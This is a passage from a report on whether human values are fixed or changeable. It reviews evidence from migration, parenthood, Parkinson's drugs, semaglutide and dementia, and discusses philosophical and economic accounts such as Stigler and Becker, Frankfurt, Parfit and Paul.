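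Moving to another country had a larger effect. The researchers surveyed 151 Polish migrants within three months of their arrival in Britain and twice more over the next year and a half. At the start, the migrants already valued self-direction and stimulation more than people of a similar age in Poland did, and valued security, conformity, tradition and power less. All of these differences except power also made them more like the British. Their values as a whole then became more similar to British ones.

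Bardi and colleagues suggest that migration has more effect because it changes so much at once. A recruit who values independence can still pursue it at weekends, but a migrant has new work, neighbours and language. This explanation seems reasonable. However, the two values that changed most clearly only partly fit the idea that migrants absorb local values. The migrants' self-direction was close to the British average when they arrived and then rose above it. Power started below both the Polish and the British averages, and rose. Perhaps people who have just emigrated care unusually little about status, and return to normal as they settle in. To test this, the researchers would have needed to follow similar people who stayed in Poland.

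Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies and found an average change of about a third of a standard deviation, though the results varied so much that this average means little. The values they could assess changed by about 0.2 standard deviations after emigration, and education was associated with changes of 0.2 to 0.3. But values changed by 0.3 to 0.5 over time even with no particular event. There is therefore little reason to attribute a change to an ordinary event unless people who didn't experience it changed less. War seemed to have a much larger effect on conservation values, at 0.94, but that figure comes from only three samples. The analysis tested whether values changed, without predicting whether they would rise or fall.

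### Becoming a parent

Some changes in values begin in the body. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* notes that puberty, body fat and social dominance can make innate drives stronger or weaker. In such cases, it helps to ask whether the change is in what the person finds rewarding without learning, what they have learned to want, how well they can hold back, or what they stand by on reflection.

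Pregnancy prepares a female mouse to be a parent before she gives birth. In 2023, Rachida Ammari and colleagues studied neurons in the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus that also matters for male sexual motivation. Late in pregnancy, females began to look after other females' pups more. Oestrogen had made these neurons quieter at rest but easier to excite, and progesterone had led them to form new connections. The neurons then responded more strongly and selectively to pups. When the researchers made the neurons insensitive to the hormones, the mice didn't become good parents even after giving birth. Some of the changes lasted at least a month, and others seemed to be permanent.

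Other experiments suggest that new mother rats not only look after pups but also find them rewarding. In 2001, Brandi Mattson and colleagues let mother rats choose between a chamber where they had been with pups and one where they had received cocaine. Eight days after giving birth, the mothers tended to prefer the pup chamber, but by day 16, when pups need less care, they tended to prefer the cocaine chamber. So primary reward probably changes around birth, and part of the change soon fades.

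Pregnancy changes the human brain too. In 2017, Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues reported scanning 25 women before and after their first pregnancy. The women lost grey matter in regions that help people understand others, and most of this loss remained two years later. Women with larger changes tended to report a stronger attachment to their babies. First-time fathers showed no comparable change. But fathers and adoptive parents also become devoted to their children, so this devotion doesn't require pregnancy hormones. Looking after a baby every day gives them many chances to learn.

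Whether parenthood changes broader values is less clear. In 2022, Nicholas Kerry and colleagues reported that parents in many countries held more socially conservative views than people without children, and that parenthood explained much of the difference in social conservatism between older and younger people. Conservative people may also be more likely to have children, but in an experiment, prompting people to think about caring for a child made their views somewhat more conservative. Surveys of Schwartz's values are little help, because Pop and David looked for studies of new parents but report no reliable result.

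A father who has started to worry about traffic may not value security in general more than he did before. He has someone new to protect, and a questionnaire about broad values might miss that. Many parents also endorse the change, saying they now see what matters in life. But people who chose to have children probably already thought children mattered, so their endorsed values may have changed less than they feel they have.

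### Dopamine drugs

In Parkinson's disease, dopamine neurons die. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking an agonist, 17.1% had a serious problem with gambling, buying, sex or binge eating, compared with 6.9% of the others. Many of the others were taking levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Levodopa was also linked to these problems, but less strongly.

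The disease itself doesn't seem to be responsible. In 2013, Weintraub and colleagues screened 168 patients who hadn't yet started treatment. They found that 18.5% reported at least some symptoms of this kind, about the same as the 20.3% of healthy people. Both figures are high because the screening also picked up mild symptoms.

The problems often go away when patients stop taking the drugs. In 2008, Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues described 12 patients who had stopped taking an agonist or greatly reduced the dose, and 10 of them no longer had the disorder. The study was small and had no comparison group. But stopping can be hard. In 2010, Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg reported that 5 of 26 patients who reduced their dose had withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety, depression and craving for the drug.

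According to the prediction-error theory, losing a bet should cause a dip in dopamine, which lowers the learned value of betting. A dopamine agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the dip, so a patient taking one may learn less from losses than from wins. In 2004, Michael Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients on medication learned better from good results than from bad ones, while patients off medication learned better from bad results.

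Learning can't be the whole explanation. If the drug raised the value of betting only through learning, the urge should remain after the patient stopped taking it, until enough losses had corrected it. But the urge can fade without more gambling, which a direct increase in wanting, as in Berridge's theory, would explain. Patients may also have less control over their actions. Their endorsed values often seem to stay the same, since many hide their gambling, regret it and are relieved when the urge has gone.

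Reckless generosity is harder to classify. In 2021, Deborah Amstutz and colleagues described a few Parkinson's patients who gave away more than they could afford, and linked this to their dopamine treatment. So few cases can't show how common the behaviour is, with or without the drugs.

A gambler on the drug can usually see that he has a problem, but someone who gives money to strangers while taking it may sincerely think he has become a better person. We could ask him again after his dose is lowered. If he is horrified by what he gave away, the drug probably changed what he wanted, and he then found reasons for it. If he misses being so generous, it is harder to say that the drug led him away from his real values.

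### Semaglutide and alcohol

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1. Some patients who took it to lose weight noticed that they also wanted less alcohol. In 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues published a randomised trial in 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who weren't seeking treatment. Participants had weekly injections of either low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks.

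At the end, the volunteers spent an afternoon in a laboratory where they could drink their favourite alcohol. Those on semaglutide drank less than those on placebo. In daily life, they also reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days.

The volunteers drank as often but stopped sooner, perhaps because alcohol had become less rewarding or because they felt full or slightly sick. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes GLP-1 receptors on cells that affect the immediate reward from a drug and aversion to it, and others in the nucleus accumbens that affect craving. The trial can't separate these effects. Craving fell over several weeks while people were still drinking, so they may have learned from experience that alcohol had become less enjoyable.

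Researchers could adapt the salt experiment by giving people semaglutide and showing them a favourite alcoholic drink before they had tasted any alcohol on the drug. If the drink already attracted them less, they couldn't have learned this from drinking on the drug.

Nothing in the trial suggests that the volunteers changed their minds about whether they should drink. For someone who has been trying to stop for years, a weaker craving would make it easier to act on a value they already had. Someone who regards wine with friends as one of life's pleasures might feel they had lost something. The trial was too small and short to show whether either effect lasts.

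### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes, often when people are in their fifties or sixties. In its most common form, memory may be fairly good at first, but patients can become rude, impulsive or indifferent to their families. Some begin to crave sweet food.

In a 2015 study, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked 248 relatives of patients how much the patient still seemed to be the same person. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Relatives reported the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in ALS. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, best predicted how much a patient's identity seemed to have changed, while memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers took other symptoms into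 account. Relatives who saw a greater change of identity also reported more damage to their relationship with the patient.

These were relatives' impressions, so we can't learn from them what the patients still valued. A husband who stops comforting his wife may no longer notice that she is upset, may notice but not feel bad about it, or may have lost the ability to start doing much of anything. These could look the same to his wife, and any of them might make her say that he isn't the man she married.

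Interviews with patients give a better idea of whether their endorsed values have changed. In 2005, Mario Mendez and colleagues compared 28 people with frontotemporal dementia and 28 with Alzheimer's disease. Sixteen of those with frontotemporal dementia had done things such as stealing, making unwanted sexual advances or driving off after an accident, compared with two of those with Alzheimer's. When interviewed, the sixteen knew their actions were wrong and said they hadn't been able to stop themselves.

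The patients may have lost some of their values as well as their self-control. They showed little concern about the harm they had done, even when they said they were sorry. They may still have known the rules, as adults with prefrontal injuries usually do, but a person can remember that stealing is wrong and no longer care about it.

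## In what sense values could be called fixed

If a man with dementia still knows the rules but no longer cares about them, whether his values have changed depends on what we mean by "values". The claim that human values are fixed is just as ambiguous, since it could be about the genes, the programme by which a brain develops, the reward function, learned values or endorsed values.

### Three senses of "fixed"

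The claim could also mean that something stays the same throughout life, that it is the same in everyone, or that experience can't alter it. Something is often fixed in one of these senses but not in another. A person's fingerprints stay the same for life but differ from everyone else's. Nearly all children lose their milk teeth on much the same schedule, whatever anyone teaches them, but their teeth are different at six and at sixteen.

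| | Same throughout life? | Same in everyone? | Beyond the reach of experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Almost. Cells pick up some mutations, and different genes are active at different ages. | No. Only identical twins have nearly the same ones. | Mostly. Smoke and sunlight can damage DNA, but learning doesn't rewrite it. |
| Developmental programme | Perhaps, but it does different things at different ages. | In outline. Nearly everyone goes through puberty, though at different ages. | No. Body fat probably affects when puberty starts, and blindness from birth changes the layout of the cortex. |
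| Reward function | This depends on whether hormones are part of the rule or an input to it. | Probably in outline, but people seem to differ in how strongly they respond. | Perhaps beyond the reach of learning, but drugs and brain damage can affect it. |
| Learned values | No, though some last for decades. | No, though people in similar circumstances learn similar ones. | No. Experience creates them. |
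| Endorsed values | Sometimes, but people can change their minds. | No, though many people endorse some of the same ones. | No. An argument or a new way of life can change them. |

Nothing in the table is fixed in all three senses. Genes last longer and change less with experience than anything else in it, but they differ between people and aren't values. The reward function is the hardest to classify, because whether it counts as fixed depends partly on how we choose to describe it.

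### One rule or two

Suppose that a kiss is worth −1 to a boy of seven, who finds it disgusting, and 2 to the same boy at seventeen. We could describe this with two rules:

child's reward from a kiss = −1

adult's reward from a kiss = 2

Or we could use one rule, in which H is his hormone level, 0 before puberty and 1 after it:

reward from a kiss = 3H − 1

Both descriptions give the right reward at both ages. According to the first, puberty changed his reward function. According to the second, only his hormones changed, just as only the animal's energy level changed when the same meal stopped being rewarding. Puberty alone therefore can't refute the claim that a person's reward function stays the same for life.

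We can combine any two rules in this way:

reward = (1 − H) × child's reward + H × adult's reward

Age could be an input to the rule, just as hormones could. If a woman loves opera at 30 and hates it at 60, we could say that she has always followed one rule, which makes opera pleasant at 30 and unpleasant at 60. If we can add any input we like, nothing she does could show that the rule has changed, so calling it fixed tells us nothing about her.

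The claim that values are fixed can be tested only if it limits in advance the inputs that values can depend on. For example, the claim might be that the reward from a kiss depends only on the kiss and the person's present hormone level, H, according to the rule 3H − 1. It would then follow that a hormone level of 0.5 makes a kiss worth 0.5, and that removing the hormone makes it disgusting again. Two people with the same hormone level would also find the kiss equally rewarding, whatever their ages and histories.

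The hamster experiments support this kind of claim for one smell, since giving juveniles testosterone was enough to make the smell rewarding to them. The female guinea pigs exposed to testosterone before birth are a harder case, because the hormone seemed to change their mating behaviour permanently. That experiment measured behaviour rather than reward, but a similar lasting effect on reward would mean the rule had changed. We could keep the rule fixed by counting past hormones as an input too, but if we can add anything from the past, the claim is empty again.

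Looking at the brain doesn't fully settle the question either, because hormones can act on existing connections between neurons and can also cause new ones to form, as progesterone did in pregnant mice. It seems natural to call the first effect a change in only an input and the second a change in the rule. Two researchers could agree on everything that happened in those mice and still disagree about whether to call it a new reward function.

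It is more useful to ask which things can change what a person finds rewarding, and for how long. If hormones can change it but praise and argument can't, that is an important fact about people, whether we describe it with one rule or several.

### Constant tastes in economics

Economists have a similar problem when people's choices change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) treated tastes as fixed in two of the three senses, comparing them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when people behave differently, economists should look for differences in prices and incomes rather than in tastes.

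Stigler and Becker argued that hearing good music increases a listener's skill while their taste stays the same. They were replying to the economist Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. On Stigler and Becker's theory, people want musical appreciation, which they produce using their time and their knowledge of music. They call this knowledge "consumption capital".

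For example, suppose a man values his time at £12 an hour and gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of Bach when he first starts listening. After several years he gets three units an hour, so the cost of a unit has fallen from £12 to £4, and he consumes more because it is cheaper. His early listening was also an investment, because it built the skill that made later listening more rewarding.

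Heroin works the other way. Each dose reduces the euphoria that a user can get from later doses, so the same euphoria takes more heroin and costs more money. Suppose one dose gives her 10 units of euphoria at first but only 2 later. If she then settles for 6 units, she takes three doses instead of one and gets less euphoria than before, although her taste for euphoria hasn't changed.

Stigler and Becker explain fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, which leads people to buy new clothes when the old ones no longer set them apart. Steven Byrnes similarly argues that people keep wanting approval while the things that earn it change.

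One objection to the thesis that tastes are constant is that an economist could attribute any change in behavior to a change in some hidden price. If a patient starts gambling after taking a dopamine agonist, for example, a defender of the thesis could say that the drug made excitement cheaper to produce. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved directly. They even call it trivial in one sense, because it amounts only to applying economists' usual reasoning as widely as possible, and they want it judged by how useful its predictions are.

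Some of those predictions could be wrong, so the theory has more content than a rule with unlimited inputs. For example, people should buy less of something when its price rises, and a tax should reduce addicts' use of harmful goods such as heroin less than it reduces a beneficial addiction such as music. Stigler and Becker also say that constant tastes, applied consistently, rule out a preference for getting things sooner. That is hard to reconcile with Keramati and Gutkin's proof that an animal needs some impatience to keep its body near the set point.

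The claim that tastes are the same in everyone is also doubtful. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment that borrowed the older paper's title and framework, found that people's preferences differ considerably. Stigler and Becker could attribute such differences to what people have learned. But they admitted they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Differences in innate reward could be part of that explanation.

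### Desires that people accept or reject

This report has so far treated people as wanting whatever their rewards or tastes lead them to choose, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005) that people can desire something without really wanting it. He imagines a father who loves his son and suddenly feels a desire to kill him. The desire is real, but it horrifies the father, and he does everything he can to keep it from affecting him. Frankfurt thinks the desire gives him no reason to act, not even a weak one that his love outweighs.

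Frankfurt says that people *identify* with a desire when they accept it, and that it then belongs to them wherever it came from. Aristotle held that people are partly responsible for their characters because their own choices helped to form them. Frankfurt thinks what matters is whether they take responsibility for their characters now. On his view, a woman's honesty can be fully her own even if it began as a childhood wish for approval.

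Frankfurt also distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table but not mind if the desire disappeared. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, and may try to revive the desire if it fades. For example, a man working abroad who notices he has stopped missing his children might start phoning them every evening.

Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Gary Watson's 1975 objection to giving a desire about a desire more authority than the first one. If a smoker wants to be rid of her craving, that is one more desire, and we could ask whether she identifies with it too. Frankfurt had said that a "decisive commitment" ends this series of questions, but Watson found this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later agreed that his account had been obscure. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt holds that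 people identify with their desires by default and disown only the ones they resist. This ends the series, but it makes identifying with a desire very easy. A man who grew up despising his neighbours and never thought about it would count as identifying with his contempt.

Frankfurt thinks some values are fixed in the further sense that people can't change them by deciding to. A mother can't stop loving her son at will, although events might weaken her love. He also thinks people can't help caring about staying alive, avoiding serious injury, having some contact with others, and being free from constant suffering or boredom. He regards these concerns as part of human nature from the start, and presumes that natural selection produced the love of life.

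### People who expect their values to change

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks her himself. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is only his later self.

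In middle age he does ask. His wife may feel that only the young man she married could release her from the promise, and that he is gone. Parfit finds this understandable because he thinks a person survives over time much as a nation does. In his view, survival depends on links such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, and there can be more or fewer of them. When a great many are gone, it may be more accurate to speak of two successive selves, just as historians separate Imperial Russia from the Soviet Union.

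Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, projects and other traits, and that his wife made her promise to all of him, not just the socialist. Beck also points out that if the older man can't release her because he is a different self, the younger man had no right to give away the older man's land. Twenty years have probably changed her too, so by the same reasoning she may no longer be his wife or be bound by her promise.

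Beck's objections make it hard to treat the two selves as separate people in law or morality, though they don't show that the older man's wishes should win. If we say that losing his ideals made him someone else, we can no longer say that *his* ideals changed. His values would be fixed by definition, much as a reward function is if it can take any input.

The Russian understands the change he fears, but L. A. Paul argues in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that some choices would change people in ways they can't understand beforehand. She asks readers to imagine a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but that no human could understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child can be similar, because it may teach parents something they couldn't have imagined and change what they want. A childless woman who prefers her present life can't just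 consult her preferences, since having a child may change them. Paul suggests that she could ask instead whether she wants to find out who she would become.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), thinks that people can still calculate, by giving weight to what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose that the woman would give life with a child 3 out of 10 now, but 9 once she was a mother. She gives life without a child 7, and would still give it 7 later if she had none. Leaving her past selves aside, the calculation depends on how much weight she gives her future self:

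| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Having a child | Not having one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

If she weights her present and future selves equally, she should stay childless, but if she gives her future self more weight, she should have the child. Pettigrew doesn't think one set of weights is right for everyone, so she has to decide how much her future self matters, and she may later see that differently. The sum also assumes that a 9 from her future self means the same as a 9 from her present self.

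### Preferences that people make up when asked

Paul and Pettigrew assume that people at least know what they prefer now. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that even this can depend on how someone asks. They offered students pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
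| Risky | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Many students chose the safe bet but asked for more money to sell the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they chose the safe bet in a pair. Preferring one bet while putting a higher price on the other makes little sense. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and don't reduce it enough for the risk, whereas people choosing focus more on the chance of winning.

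They later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that poor experimental methods caused the effect, but they found it too. People probably had no settled preference between the bets that could be fixed or changed, and constructed one when they had to answer.

People do seem to settle some of their values later. Lukas Gloor, who described the choice between skiing and staying at home in *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, thinks human values are undefined in many places, but that people sometimes turn one into a *life goal*. They make the goal part of their identity, pursue it strategically and try not to lose it. The goal also becomes separate from the needs that first led them to it.

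A student might join an animal charity because her friends work there. If helping animals becomes her life goal, she may leave those friends for a charity that does more good. She may also avoid a well-paid job because she fears it would make her care less. Gloor says that people can redescribe their options to resist temptation as well as to make excuses, so she might come to see the salary as a trap. He accepts that even dedicated people can abandon a life goal if circumstances are bad enough, and they may then feel that their past self was a different person.

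Another participant in the discussion suggests that learned values can persist without any such decision, because they influence which new values a person accepts. Someone who learned as a child not to steal may later be attracted to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness. But utilitarianism seems to allow robbing a bank to help the poor. He might keep his old value by rejecting utilitarianism, using it only to choose charities, or adopting a version that forbids theft.

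The participant thinks this explains why values change less easily with age, since older people already have a value for most situations. The surveys give this only mixed support, because life-changing events seemed to matter more than age. Perhaps older people's values change less mainly because they encounter fewer things that would change their minds.

### The best case on each side

The best case that values are stable combines Frankfurt's basic concerns with the innate drives. People everywhere try to avoid pain, danger and isolation, and most of their other wants develop from such concerns. Someone who gives up comfort for a cause still minds pain but cares about the cause more. Adults' priorities also stay fairly stable over time, after allowing for noise in surveys.

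One objection is that these concerns are too general to explain most of what people disagree about. Two sisters who both want company may seek it in different places, one in a convent and the other in a nightclub. Frankfurt's argument also assumes that we couldn't make sense of someone who loved death or isolation for its own sake, but this may only show the limits of our sympathy. And if we explain every exception by saying the person cares more about something else, the argument becomes as hard to test as a claim about a reward function with unlimited inputs.

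The strongest argument against the stability of people's values is that they can change at every level where we can test them. Hormones alter what is rewarding, experience alters what people have learned to want, and asking a question differently can reverse a preference within minutes. The young Russian in Derek Parfit's thought experiment expects to lose even the ideals he regards as essential to himself.

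A defender of stability could answer that the bets involved small sums and choices nobody had thought about. No experiment has shown that rewording a question can make a mother stop caring about her child. Many gamblers on dopamine drugs also seem to have kept the values they endorsed despite their urges. But this answer doesn't apply to the Russian, who in middle age may be healthy, well informed and sincere when he says he wants to keep his land.
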